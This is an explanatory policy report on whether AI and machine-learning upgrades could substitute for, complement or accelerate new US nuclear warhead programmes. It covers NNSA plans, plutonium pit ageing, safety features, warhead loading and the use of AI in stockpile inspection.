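# Upgrading nuclear arsenals with AI instead of new warheads: options, costs and arms control

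## Nuclear forces and the choice between new warheads and upgrades

A nuclear force is the set of weapons, carriers, command systems and factories with which a state threatens nuclear retaliation. All of these age. The explosives and polymers inside a warhead change over decades, missiles wear out, and spare parts for old electronics become hard to find. A government with an ageing force can build new weapons or refurbish the ones it has. Machine learning has added ways to upgrade an existing force. Money that might have bought a new warhead could instead pay for software that inspects old warheads, guides existing missiles, improves warning of an attack or keeps communications working. The United States is the best-documented case, because its nuclear weapons agency has to justify each warhead to Congress. That agency is currently moving towards new weapons and wants to use AI to produce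 them sooner.

### The parts of a nuclear force

The warhead is the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, not the missile or aircraft that carries it. It contains the pit, the plutonium core that starts the chain reaction in a thermonuclear weapon. Brandon Williams heads the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which designs, builds and maintains US warheads. Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, told a House subcommittee in April that non-nuclear components make up the overwhelming majority of a weapon. These include power sources, cables and radiation-resistant chips. Some parts have short lives. Tritium, for example, is a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays, so technicians must replenish it throughout a warhead's service. Technicians can therefore replace much of what ages in a warhead without touching the nuclear design.

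The United States spreads its warheads over three kinds of delivery system, known as the triad: Minuteman III missiles in silos, Trident II missiles on submarines, and bombers with gravity bombs and cruise missiles. Submarines at sea are the hardest to find, so they contribute most to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. New delivery systems are coming for all three parts of the triad, including the Sentinel missile for the silos and the Columbia class of submarine. Several warhead programmes are timed to match a new delivery system.

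Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connects these forces to the people authorized to order their use. It covers the satellites and radars that warn of an attack, the systems that support leaders' decisions, and the links that carry orders to the crews.

The US nuclear weapons complex has about 60,000 workers at eight main sites, according to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget document it sent to Congress in April 2026. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia engineers much of the rest. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee processes uranium and lithium, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina handles tritium, Kansas City makes non-nuclear components, Pantex in Texas assembles and dismantles weapons, and the Nevada site hosts experiments. Los Alamos also makes pits, and NNSA is building a second pit factory at Savannah River. *The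 U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Fink, 2025) describes concerns in Congress about whether NNSA can finish such projects on time and within budget, and hire enough people.

NNSA is part of the Department of Energy. The missiles, bombers, submarines and most of NC3 belong to the Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War. A legislator who wanted to fund better targeting or warning software instead of a new warhead would therefore have to move money between departments, and officials who save money in one department may see no benefit from what the other does with it.

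### Life extension, modification and new design

Life extension refurbishes an existing warhead by replacing aging parts, without a new nuclear design. A modification changes what the weapon can do, or what can carry it, while staying close to a design already in service. A new design starts from a military requirement rather than a particular weapon in the stockpile, though its makers may still use proven components.

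NNSA's phase numbers suggest whether the agency considers a weapon new or existing. Work on a new weapon passes through Phases 1 to 6, from concept assessment to full-scale production. Work on an existing weapon passes through the same stages, numbered 6.1 to 6.6. The W93 was due to enter Phase 3, an engineering stage, at the start of fiscal year 2027. The W87-1 and W80-5 are in Phase 6.3, the equivalent stage for existing weapons. In weapon names, W stands for a missile warhead and B for a bomb dropped by an aircraft. The dates below come from the NNSA budget document and use US fiscal years, which begin in October of the previous calendar year.

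| Weapon | Carrier | Place on the scale | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61-13 | Bomber aircraft | Modification of the B61 bomb | First unit May 2025; now in full production |
| W80-4 | Air-launched cruise missile (Long Range Standoff) | Life extension | First unit by September 2027 |
| W80-5 | Sea-launched cruise missile | Modification | Limited deployment by September 2032; initial capability by September 2034 |
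| W87-1 | Sentinel land-based missile | Modification, according to NNSA; critics call it new | First unit in fiscal 2033 |
| W93 | Submarine-launched ballistic missile | New design | First unit in fiscal 2035 |

Warheads take longer to develop the more they differ from existing designs. NNSA made the B61-13 a formal programme in fiscal 2024 and built the first one in May 2025. NNSA (2026) announced that by September 2026 Y-12 had finished one major set of components for the entire production run, seven months early. The W93 completed its concept phase in fiscal 2022 and is due in 2035, some thirteen years later. For the W80-5, NNSA says the tight schedule forces it to choose a design that relies heavily on weapons already in the field and needs only limited testing. Much of the agency's interest in AI is in shortening development so that an unfamiliar weapon need not take a decade longer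 than a familiar one.

Which warheads count as new is partly a matter of dispute. NNSA describes the W87-1 as a modified version of the W87-0, a warhead already on Minuteman missiles, with better safety, security and protection against unauthorised use. Dylan Spaulding, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group, counts it as a new warhead in *It's Time to Rethink US Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing* (2025). His usage has some merit, because the W87-1 is the main warhead that will use the new pits from Los Alamos. By that measure the W93 is harder to call new, since Spaulding reports that NNSA has conceded that up to half of the W93s will use pits from older weapons. "New" can thus mean new physics, new plutonium or a new military purpose, and a weapon may be new in only one of these senses. The purpose matters most for judging whether an upgrade could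 replace a new weapon. Williams presented the B61-13, a modification, as giving the President more options against hardened and large-area targets, which routine refurbishment would not have provided.

The budget document also adds a line for "future programs" beyond these five designs, covering an air-delivered weapon provisionally named NDS-A and two projects from a new rapid-development team. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, thinks the line hints at three new weapons: probably a bunker-buster, a warhead being studied under the name WXX, and perhaps a future sea-based strategic warhead. In November, a draft Senate spending bill proposed $77 million for a project identified only as the B94. Trevithick (2026) points out in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades* that NDS-A is the only known project that fits the name,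 though officials had not confirmed the connection. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) notes that the B94 does not appear in NNSA's request. It also describes a Senate committee's defence bill, not enacted as of 2 December, that would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

### From stewardship to production

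The United States carried out its last nuclear explosive test in 1992. Since then it has relied on stockpile stewardship, which keeps warheads reliable through inspection, experiment and simulation. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) still described the agency's task as sustaining the stockpile without underground explosive tests. But the same plan already included the W93 and a goal of at least 80 pits a year. It also stated that NNSA had to move from decades of studying an ageing stockpile to the timely delivery of a modernised one, so this change of direction predates the current administration.

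In his April 2026 testimony, Williams told the subcommittee that "NNSA will no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons quickly to meet military requirements. He justified this by saying that the United States now faces two nuclear rivals of comparable strength, Russia and China. His highest priority was to restore the capacity to make pits, special materials, explosives and non-nuclear parts in quantity. Los Alamos is to produce at least 100 pits by the end of 2028 and eventually more than 60 a year. The new rapid-development team is to demonstrate a novel weapon system within two years and have it ready for the military in another two.

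The word "solely" matters because stewardship continues as one job among several. Williams also promised to keep maintaining the present stockpile, and he praised the agency's research side for its understanding of how plutonium ages and how warheads perform. NNSA's office for maintaining existing warheads has changed its name from Stockpile Sustainment to Stockpile Operations, but the agency says its duties are the same.

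It is harder to judge how much of the shift has reached production. Williams could point to the early B61-13 and to a W80-4 component that arrived 18 months ahead of schedule. In November, NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the country could make a specialised weapons material for the first time in two decades. But Williams also told Congress that the production complex lacked both the capability and the capacity for its expanded mission, and he called the delays and overruns on its large projects embarrassing.

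Outside critics are harsher. The Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico organisation that has long campaigned against NNSA's plans, sent its director to an industry conference in January 2026. In *U.S. nuclear warhead agency to "go fast" to fill "deterrence gaps"* (2026), he reports that officials spoke of a "production mindset" and expected to cut the time for designing and developing a weapon by a factor of two to three. He also states that Los Alamos produced one pit in the previous year, against a legal requirement of 30 for 2026. The details need caution because he is an opponent of the plans and offers no official documents for the remarks, but he and Williams agree on the general direction of NNSA's plans.

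### Three roles for AI

AI can stand in three relations to a new warhead, and much confusion in the debate comes from running them together.

An AI upgrade is a substitute when a government chooses it instead of a new warhead. For example, machine learning applied to decades of inspection records could give engineers enough confidence in an old warhead to keep it for another 30 years, and the government might then cancel its successor.

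An AI upgrade is a complement to a new warhead when a government buys both. For example, software that combines satellite and radar data to reduce false alarms of attack is useful whatever warheads the country owns, and buying it gives nobody a reason to stop building new ones.

AI is an accelerator when it makes the new warhead quicker or cheaper to build. Engineers might use an AI model to propose and screen thousands of versions of a component, and reach production years earlier as a result. NNSA's test vehicle Aires Tide is a demonstration of this kind. It went from design to flight testing on a much shorter timeline, according to NNSA (2026).

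The role of an AI tool depends on its effect on the warhead programme. The same fast simulation can help certify a 40-year-old warhead and help design its replacement. To identify the effect, one can ask whether, without the AI, the government would have to revive a warhead it had cancelled, would carry on as before, or would wait longer for one it was already building. Since every proposal "uses AI for modernisation", this question is more informative than asking whether a proposal does so.

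The roles also interact. If AI acts as an accelerator, making new warheads cheap and quick to build, refurbishing old ones looks less attractive, which weakens the case for AI as a substitute. But a country that can build a weapon at short notice arguably needs fewer in store. AI would then substitute for stored warheads, though hardly for new designs, and only if the government chose to hold fewer.

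### Who wants which

NNSA says it wants AI to speed up its weapons work. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, describes the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative that links the national laboratories' supercomputers and classified data with AI. He writes that it will improve warhead designs, help discover new materials and make production faster for the stockpile. He wants planned upgrades sooner, and weapons beyond the current programme soon enough to influence adversaries' decisions. He considers AI appropriate for designing and building weapons, but says the decision to use them belongs to the President alone.

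A 2025 law gave NNSA $115 million to use AI to speed up its missions. The Los Alamos Study Group reports that the two design laboratories claimed at the January conference to have made their warhead design calculations 20 times faster. Officials expected a much smaller gain, two- to threefold, in overall development time. The difference is plausible because calculation is only part of the work, and people still have to make the parts, test them and assemble the weapon.

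UCS takes the opposite position. Spaulding would forgo new warheads and continue refurbishing existing designs, nearly all of which, he says, have already been refurbished successfully. If the government insists on a new warhead, he would have it use up the supply of old pits first. He also suggests arming every land-based missile with the existing W87-0, or giving up land-based missiles altogether. NNSA replies that the reuse of old nuclear components is reaching its limit and that the country cannot go on without the ability to make pits. AI plays no part in Spaulding's argument. If he is right, new warheads are unnecessary even without AI, and the savings from forgoing them should be attributed to ordinary life extension. AI would be a substitute for new warheads only where refurbishment without it would fall short.

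The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, comes nearest to favouring new technology over new weapons. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, NTI's Isabelle Williams and colleagues (2025) conclude that nuclear modernisation should emphasise innovation over replacing Cold War systems. They object that the United States is replacing weapons and delivery systems designed for the last century without first working out what is now needed to prevent nuclear war.

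The study draws on interviews with 32 senior experts in nuclear security and technology, including the director of Lawrence Livermore, the arms control scholar James Acton, the cryptographer Martin Hellman and the writer Cory Doctorow. The interviewers asked six questions about the risks and opportunities of AI and other commercial technologies, how far decision-makers were considering them, and what investments and rules might help. From the answers, they identified three risks (new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces, new paths to escalation, and easier proliferation and terrorism) and three opportunities (better warning, more robust deterrence with less incentive for an arms race, and new tools for arms control). The study reports a range of views, and the interviewees do not necessarily agree with all of it. Interviews can show which ideas these experts hold, but they cannot establish that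 an AI warning system would work or that a given warhead is dispensable.

Shaw and colleagues make correspondingly general recommendations, without naming a warhead to cancel. They ask Congress to set up a commission on nuclear security innovation, modelled on the one that reported on AI in 2021, and to create new ways of bringing commercial technology firms into the field, such as a dedicated innovation unit.

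Some of the study's ideas would suit NNSA well. One interviewee imagined a fully digitised weapons complex, and the same discussion included a recommendation to use digital twins, which are digital records and models of individual parts or weapons, updated with measurements from each one. The study links this vision to a 2006 NNSA plan for a "responsive infrastructure" that could produce tailored weapons in place of a larger stockpile of old ones. It also quotes an interviewee who hoped that building things fast and cheaply enough would unsettle adversaries and bring them to the negotiating table. Williams makes a similar claim for his own programme, arguing that the ability to field tailored weapons quickly will discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with novel ones. A policy meant to favour innovation over replacing weapons can therefore lead to faster replacement unless somebody specifies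 what will not be built.

No one in American policy has yet named a warhead to give up in exchange for AI upgrades. The fiscal 2027 plans continue all five warheads in the table and prepare for more. In his testimony, Williams also asked for AI and supercomputing, but he didn't offer to give up a warhead in return. Congress has left open the use of AI in both weapons design and stockpile stewardship, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has asked NNSA for a briefing that covers the two together.

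### Other nuclear-armed states

Little is publicly known about warhead programmes outside the United States, and much of the information comes from the US government, which has its own policies to argue for. Williams told Congress that Russia was developing several "exotic, destabilizing weapons" and that China, by Pentagon projections, could exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. He also cited State Department reporting that China had secretly carried out explosive tests. Neither country publishes anything like NNSA's warhead-by-warhead budget. The United Kingdom is developing its own warhead, the A21, in parallel with the W93, and British and American teams are collaborating on the work. France ended explosive testing in 1996 and maintains its warheads through simulation and laboratory experiments. Even less is known about how these countries use AI. Shaw and colleagues cite the RAND researcher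 Edward Geist, who argues that Russia is already shaping its arms purchases for a world in which AI makes deception easier than detection, but his argument concerns Russia's forces in general, not warhead design. Satellite images can show new silos but not which models a weapons laboratory runs, so outsiders largely have to guess how far AI is replacing new warheads or speeding up their development in these four countries.

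## What a new warhead is meant to fix, and whether an upgrade could do it

An upgrade can replace a new warhead only if it meets the same need. American officials and their supporters give five reasons for new warheads: pits are getting old, newer weapons could be safer, some targets require effects that present weapons lack, missiles may have to carry more warheads, and designers and factories need practice. Evidence about one reason often has little bearing on the others. For example, proof that pits last a century would not show whether missiles need to carry more warheads.

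### Ageing pits

Pits age because plutonium is radioactive. When a plutonium atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus, turns into uranium and knocks about 2,500 neighbouring atoms out of place. Most of them return at once, but some damage remains and helium collects in the metal. Spaulding (2025) explains in *Plutonium Pit Production* that scientists worried the metal would eventually swell, as some reactor steels do, or behave differently under compression.

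JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, defines the end of a pit's life in *Plutonium Aging* (2026) as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin in a particular weapon. Margin is the difference between how well a part should perform and the minimum that still works. Engineers divide it by their uncertainty about those figures, and are confident if the ratio is far above one but concerned if it is near one. Ageing can lower the ratio by shrinking the margin, but so can limited knowledge of ageing, which increases the uncertainty. Better measurement can therefore lengthen the time for which engineers will vouch for a pit, without any change to the pit itself.

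Livermore and Los Alamos began studying old plutonium in 1997. Some samples were 15 to 44 years old and included metal from old pits. To simulate older plutonium, the researchers made other samples with a few per cent of a plutonium isotope that decays much faster, so that damage built up 14 to 16 times as quickly. By 2006 these samples had reached an effective age of 65 years, and the researchers found no significant loss of strength and no swelling. NNSA announced that most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON reviewed the work and, in a January 2007 report, put the credible minimum lifetime of most pit types above 100 years. Engineers had already proposed or begun remedies for the remaining types, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2007). These figures are minimums, not predicted dates of failure. The physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, who wrote the foreword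 to Spaulding's report, noted in 2025 that no other lifetime estimate had been published.

Later results were also reassuring. By 2015 the oldest artificially aged samples had reached an effective age of 200 years. Their volume had changed by at most 0.25 per cent, and they had become slightly stronger. However, accelerated ageing speeds up the damage but not the healing, which depends on heat. The researchers keep samples at several temperatures to compensate, though Spaulding accepts that some effects may depend on how fast the damage occurs. Small samples also cannot show how a whole assembly behaves.

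By 2019 research on how pits age had slowed. JASON found no impending problem but complained that the laboratories had given the research too little priority. In a letter quoted by SRS Watch, a group that monitors the Savannah River Site, the panel urged that "pit manufacturing be re-established as expeditiously as possible" alongside further research. NNSA drew up a ten-year research plan in 2021. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office, the plan is meant to improve predictions of how long pits will last in each weapon.

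JASON's 2026 review covers the first half of that plan. Tests before 2010 showed no degradation that mattered for performance, but researchers have since seen some ageing effects, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. JASON still concluded that the plutonium appears to be ageing slowly and that the changes "do not call into question present weapons performance". Updated assessments for each weapon are due by fiscal 2030.

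When the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the unclassified summary of the review, NNSA at first blacked out all of it, according to the group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The agency released the summary's text on 7 August but still withholds the full report (Liang, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, 2026). Outsiders therefore don't know what the new effects are, which pits show them or how much margin they use up.

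Both sides have read more into JASON's work than it supports. In October, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) criticised NNSA's haste in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, under a summary line that called ageing "a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist". But JASON did find some ageing, and it told NNSA to establish pit production to have options if a problem appears. NNSA has cited uncertainty about ageing as a reason to make 80 pits a year as close to 2030 as possible, but nothing in JASON's summary supports that rate or date.

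Even if pits age slowly, a cautious planner could want a pit plant long before any of them fails, because replacing them all would take decades. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, so at 80 pits a year the job would take roughly 46 years. Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made nearly all of today's pits, stopped production in 1989. If its newest pits lasted only 85 years, replacement would have to start around 2028; if they lasted 100, it could wait until about 2043. A smaller stockpile or a faster plant would allow a later start. But NNSA intends to use the first decade or more of production for the W87-1 and W93, which will renew old pits only to the extent that these warheads replace older ones.

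Machine learning could help detect signs of ageing and reduce the uncertainty, but it cannot reverse radioactive decay. JASON also advised caution about statistical analyses of historical data that were not collected to identify a specific effect. It called some of these analyses "multivariate, difficult, and risky" and wanted rigorous outside review before officials relied on them. That warning would apply to a model trained on decades of inspection records.

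### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The 85-year and 100-year estimates almost immediately affected the political debate over the Reliable Replacement Warhead, an NNSA programme begun in 2004 that comprised two designs. One was partly a study of whether the laboratories could certify a weapon with a new pit design and a new manufacturing process. The other would have put existing pits into a warhead carried by aircraft. The American Physical Society, in an account of the debate in 2007, noted that JASON's finding had cast doubt on the need for the programme. Members of both parties opposed it, and it ended in 2009. That year, JASON said that life extension could continue "for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence".

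The Obama administration promised in 2010 not to develop new nuclear warheads, but agreed to pay for modernisation to win Republican votes for New START, the arms treaty with Russia. In 2012 officials revived the idea of new warheads in another form, proposing three "interoperable" ones that would fit both land-based and submarine missiles. They later dropped the interoperability, and two of the proposals became the W87-1 and the W93. Spaulding takes this history as evidence that pressure for new warheads came before the Russian and Chinese actions that officials now cite. The chronology supports him, but later events can give a programme a better justification than it began with. The lifetime estimate weakened the argument from ageing but settled little, because supporters of new warheads then relied more on safety, flexibility and skills.

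### Safety features

The main safety improvement available is a less sensitive explosive. Nuclear weapons use chemical explosives to compress the plutonium pit. In the W78, the older of the two warheads on Minuteman missiles, a fire or severe shock could detonate these explosives. US warheads are meant to produce no nuclear yield in such an accident, but the explosion could scatter plutonium dust, which can cause cancer if inhaled. Insensitive high explosive makes such an explosion much less likely and also simplifies work at the Pantex assembly plant.

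NNSA says it cannot fit insensitive explosive into the W78 through life extension because the warhead's shell is too small. If that is right, life extension cannot make the W78 as safe as a new warhead. But the W87-0 already has insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit, so the United States could retire the W78, rely on the W87-0 and get most of the safety improvement without making anything new.

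The safety case is weaker for the W93. The Navy resisted insensitive explosive for more than 30 years because it is heavier and reduces a missile's range. Livermore has since developed lighter versions. But the warheads on a Trident missile sit around the third stage's fuel, which could itself explode, so insensitive explosive would improve safety mostly during manufacture, transport and disassembly. Garwin and von Hippel add that accidents have scattered plutonium from weapons on aircraft but never from ballistic missile warheads.

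AI might make handling accidents rarer, but it would not make them less severe, because software cannot change the chemistry of an explosive.

### New military effects

Planners sometimes want a weapon to do something that no weapon in the stockpile does well. The usual example is destroying deeply buried bunkers. Between 2003 and 2005 the government studied the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator for this purpose. It was to reuse the nuclear package of the B83 bomb, the most powerful weapon in the arsenal, so even this new capability did not require a new pit. Congress ended its funding in 2005. David Hobson, the Republican who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, said the country could not argue against the spread of nuclear weapons abroad while pursuing more usable ones at home.

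Modifying old weapons has also produced other new effects. Engineers gave the B61-12 bomb a guided tail, which made it more accurate. NNSA maintained that the bomb's overall capability had not changed, because the accuracy came with a lower yield. Spaulding replies that a more accurate bomb suits different situations and may change how the military plans to use it. In 2018 the Pentagon asked for a low-yield submarine warhead and a new sea-launched cruise missile. Dodge (2018) argues for new designs in *Aged U.S. Nuclear Stockpile and Infrastructure Must Evolve to Address 21st-Century Threats*, a Heritage Foundation report, but acknowledges that both weapons could use existing warhead types.

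AI upgrades would help most when a weapon falls short in finding its target or hitting it precisely, and much less when it falls short in its physical effect. An algorithm may locate a tunnel entrance and steer a bomb towards it, but it cannot make the bomb survive impact with rock. Weight is another physical limit. The Navy's next submarines will have fewer missile tubes than the present ones, and the Pentagon and NNSA want the W93 to be light enough to compensate, so that submarines can threaten hardened targets from further away.

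### More warheads per missile: the W87-1

Garwin and von Hippel say the justification for the W87-1 programme is to preserve the option of returning to the Cold War loading of three warheads on each land-based missile. The United States moved to a single warhead per missile between 2001 and 2014. They report that NNSA plans about 800 W87-1s for 400 missiles. The United States already has an estimated 540 W87-0s, enough to put one on every missile and keep 140 in reserve. Adding 800 W87-1s would put two more on each missile, for a total of 1,200 loaded warheads.

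The bipartisan Strategic Posture Commission reported to Congress in October 2023. According to the summary in Roberts (2025), *From Stewardship to Transformation*, it warned that the United States was facing several nuclear rivals with a smaller version of a force designed in the middle of the twentieth century. It urged the government to do more than replace old systems with modern equivalents, and suggested considering several warheads on each Sentinel missile. New START's limits lapsed in February 2026, and China is adding to its forces. On this view, the country may have to expand its deployed force quickly, regardless of how old its pits are.

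Spaulding answers that any extra warheads belong on submarines, whose Trident missiles have room for more of the existing W76 and W88 warheads. A silo, unlike a submarine at sea, is visible from space, and putting more warheads on its missile makes it a more valuable target. The Pentagon and NNSA came close to this view in 2020 when, arguing for the W93, they told Congress that using land-based missiles as the hedge would increase reliance on launching while under attack. Spaulding would prefer to give up land-based missiles, which would remove the need for both Sentinel and the W87-1.

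Existing warheads could provide modern safety features or let each missile carry several warheads, but probably not both. The W87-0 has the safety features, but there are too few to put three on every missile, and Spaulding writes that Sentinel cannot carry more than one. About 600 W78s exist, and a Minuteman can hold three, but they use the older explosive. The case for the W87-1 is therefore strongest if a government insists on both modern safety and multiple warheads. If it is willing to stay with one warhead per missile, it can use the W87-0 and refurbish it again when necessary.

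Military planners also like to have two warhead types for each part of the triad, in case one proves defective. Spaulding points out that the W87-1 is so similar to the W87-0 that a design flaw might affect both, but newly made parts would give some protection against a fault caused by age. NNSA suggested in 2018 that the W87-1 could use old pits if unforeseen circumstances required it, and Spaulding now thinks some W87-1s may do so. Reusing pits could save time. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) describes an internal memo that sets Los Alamos a target of 60 pits a year by the end of 2028. Even at that rate, making 800 pits would take more than 13 years.

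AI cannot supply extra warheads. Greater accuracy might reduce the number that planners think they need for a given set of targets, but military leaders would have to agree to lower the requirement.

### The W93 and the reuse of old pits

In 2020 the Pentagon and NNSA left open which warhead the W93 would replace. Garwin and von Hippel think it would most likely be the W76-1, which makes up about 80 per cent of the warheads available for submarines. The W76-1 and the W88 have both had recent work and should last for decades, so Spaulding questions the need for a third submarine warhead, particularly one with a yield similar to the W88's. Supporters can still point to the W93's lower weight, and cancelling it would affect Britain's parallel programme.

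Garwin and von Hippel ask why NNSA would put old pits in only up to half of the W93s rather than all of them. Pantex stores more than 15,000 pits from dismantled weapons, of which 4,000 to 5,000 are thought to form a reserve for possible reuse. Reuse also has a precedent in the W89, a warhead cancelled after the Cold War that was to combine recycled pits with insensitive explosive. Its designers are believed to have tested that combination in a full nuclear explosion before testing ended in 1992. Spaulding identifies the recycled pits as those of the W68, of which the United States built 5,250. But the foreword to his report says that no authoritative source has named the donor warhead, and that the W68 identification comes from an anonymous, apparently knowledgeable source.

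The condition of the stored pits is also uncertain. Moisture and some packing materials can corrode plutonium, and a federal safety board found that the share of pits in unsealed containers rose from 8 per cent in 2014 to 14 per cent in 2021. No public inventory shows how many pits have corroded, and Spaulding wants Congress to require one before funding more new pits.

A reused pit would also be old by the time its new warhead retired. The first W93 is due in fiscal 2035 and a warhead typically serves for 30 to 40 years, so a pit made in 1980 and reused in that warhead would be 85 to 95 years old at retirement. That is within JASON's lifetime estimate of more than 100 years for most pit types, but it reaches or exceeds the laboratories' original minimum of 85. Spaulding says that most reserve pits are young enough, and he may be right, but the updated lifetime estimates due by 2030 matter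 more for a reused pit than for one already in service.

AI could be most useful here in reducing the number of new pits NNSA has to make. Models trained on inspection data might help engineers identify sound pits that could be reused from the thousands in storage. The new warhead, the W93, would still go ahead, but the saving could be large. Spaulding argues that reusing pits for the W93 would probably remove the need for the Savannah River plant, whose main building now has a budget of $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026).

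### Keeping designers and factories in practice

Supporters of new warheads also argue that a country which only maintains weapons forgets how to make them. Scheber (2025) argues in *Responsive Infrastructure*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, that life extension exercises only a limited set of skills at a time. According to Dodge, this is because refurbishment starts from an old design, so engineers never have to balance performance, safety, cost and ease of manufacture across a whole weapon. By 2018, she wrote, most people with hands-on design experience were dead, retired or close to retirement. The factories also lost skills, including those for the production process that NNSA restored in November.

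Scheber also complains that the laboratories depend too much on computer simulation. An experienced designer told him and a colleague in 2015 that "the codes always lie", meaning that young designers need experiments to learn where simulations fail. One such expert thought the laboratories should do about 12 hydrodynamic experiments a year, which use conventional explosives to study how weapon materials behave. They did four in 2013 and seven in 2014, and Los Alamos did four at its main facility in 2023. Scheber wants more experiments, together with prototypes or new warheads on which designers can develop their judgement. If he is right, AI alone cannot give designers the experience they need. A surrogate model learns from the simulation code, so it may reproduce the code's errors, and designers who used it could work even less with physical evidence.

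The laboratory directors are more enthusiastic about computing. Roberts, who runs a research centre at Livermore, published papers by all three of them in November 2025. In his preface he says that maintaining old capabilities has proved an inadequate strategy against more varied threats. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, wants development to take far less time. She describes how Livermore and Sandia used simulations and ground experiments to keep the W87-1 on schedule when delays to Sentinel held up its test flights. Their approach postpones the need for full-scale flight tests by several years. Livermore has also made a digital twin of a part as it was manufactured, using measurements from sensors on the machine that made it. These methods speed up the development of a new warhead, but engineers could apply many of them to old ones.

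Budil's proposals do not always require a new nuclear design. She favours regular, smaller updates to existing systems, partly because they keep production lines busy and workers proficient. A rolling programme of life extensions could partly achieve this, but it would not teach designers to create a complete weapon or give NNSA experience of making pits in quantity.

Two intermediate options would preserve some skills without building 800 new warheads. John Harvey, a former Pentagon official quoted by Dodge, suggested building a few prototypes for practice and storing them. Spaulding would keep pit production at a research scale, at Los Alamos alone, until the existing stockpile needed more. But a workshop able to make a handful of pits may struggle to make 80 a year in an emergency. The Strategic Posture Commission regarded a working production complex as part of the country's hedge against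 unexpected failures and threats, and a small workshop would provide only part of that hedge.

The laboratories have an institutional interest in new work. Spaulding suspects that the main benefit of the W87-1 is to keep the weapons complex relevant, and Livermore has praised the programme for "invigorating the enterprise". The loss of skills is still real, and the need for practice is a reason to build something difficult from time to time, but it does not show that the military needs large numbers of new warheads. AI can organise old records and help train newcomers, but it cannot give a technician years of experience in handling plutonium.

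The table compares the ways of meeting each need.

| Need | Life extension or existing warheads | Pit reuse | AI upgrade | What may still require new production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing pits | Replaces other ageing parts; present pits appear sound for decades | Supplies spares, but of similar age | Can narrow uncertainty; cannot stop decay | Eventual replacement pits, and capacity in case ageing proves faster |
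| Safety features | W87-0 already has them; NNSA says the W78 cannot | Possible with insensitive explosive, on the W89 precedent | Cannot change the explosive | New explosives and casings for some warheads, though not always new pits |
| New military effects | Guidance and lower yields are possible on old designs | Can supply the pit for a new design | Helps find and hit targets; cannot add physical effects | Effects or weight savings beyond existing designs |
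| More warheads per missile | Enough W87-0s for one each; submarines have spare room | Could supply pits for some W87-1s | Cannot add warheads; may reduce the number required | Up to 800 W87-1s for full loading with modern safety features |
| Practice for designers and factories | Exercises some skills | Exercises some pit work, but not casting new plutonium | Preserves records and aids training; no substitute for experiments | Prototypes and small pit runs; larger runs to prove capacity |

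## Machine learning in warhead maintenance and design

A government can keep an old warhead only if its engineers can show that it still works, and since 1992 American engineers have had to do so without nuclear test explosions. Machine learning can help them learn more from each inspection and simulation, but it can also help them design a replacement. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben et al., 2023) sets out NNSA's plans for both uses and proposes AI for every phase of a warhead's life, from discovering materials to design, manufacture and maintenance.

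In October 2025 David Beck, then the nominee to run NNSA's weapons programmes, told senators in writing that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise all current warheads, according to The Washington Times (2025). "Using AI" could mean anything from searching documents to designing components, so descriptions of individual tasks are more informative.

### Choosing and inspecting warheads

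Maintenance follows a yearly cycle. NNSA withdraws a few warheads of each type from service, and technicians take them apart. Specialists examine and test the components, destroying some of them in the process. Engineers then use the findings in computer simulations to judge whether the warhead would still work. The directors of the three weapons laboratories report on the condition of each warhead type to the secretaries of energy and defence, who forward the reports to the President. The directors must also say whether they need a nuclear explosive test to resolve a problem.

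Technicians open only a small sample of warheads each year, so they can miss a fault. In an invented example, 5 per cent of the warheads of one type have a bad cable, and technicians open ten at random each year. The chance of missing the fault in the first year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. After three years and 30 warheads, it is still about 21 per cent. Better image analysis would not change these figures, because technicians have no images of unopened warheads.

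AI could help more by suggesting which warheads to open. Suppose a search of old factory records shows that all the bad cables came from one batch, which went into a fifth of the warheads. A quarter of the warheads in that group would then have the fault, and a sample of ten from the group would miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. *Genesis is sold as AI for science* (Scoles, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy plans to use AI to search its archive of classified experiments and weapons tests. Many such records are old and hard to use. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, told an online forum that the lab's designers are reading the original build books from Rocky Flats to learn how workers there made pits (MacInnes, *How Is The U.S. Modernizing The Nuclear Tip Of The Spear?*). NNSA would still need random samples, since records can only help technicians find faults that somebody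 already suspects.

In principle, sensors inside warheads could eventually let engineers monitor the whole stockpile instead of a sample of ten warheads a year. Ahrens and colleagues write that the laboratories are developing ways to monitor components in place, and that machine learning could compare the readings with a model of a healthy component. But someone would have to install the sensors, and each sensor is another part that can age and fail.

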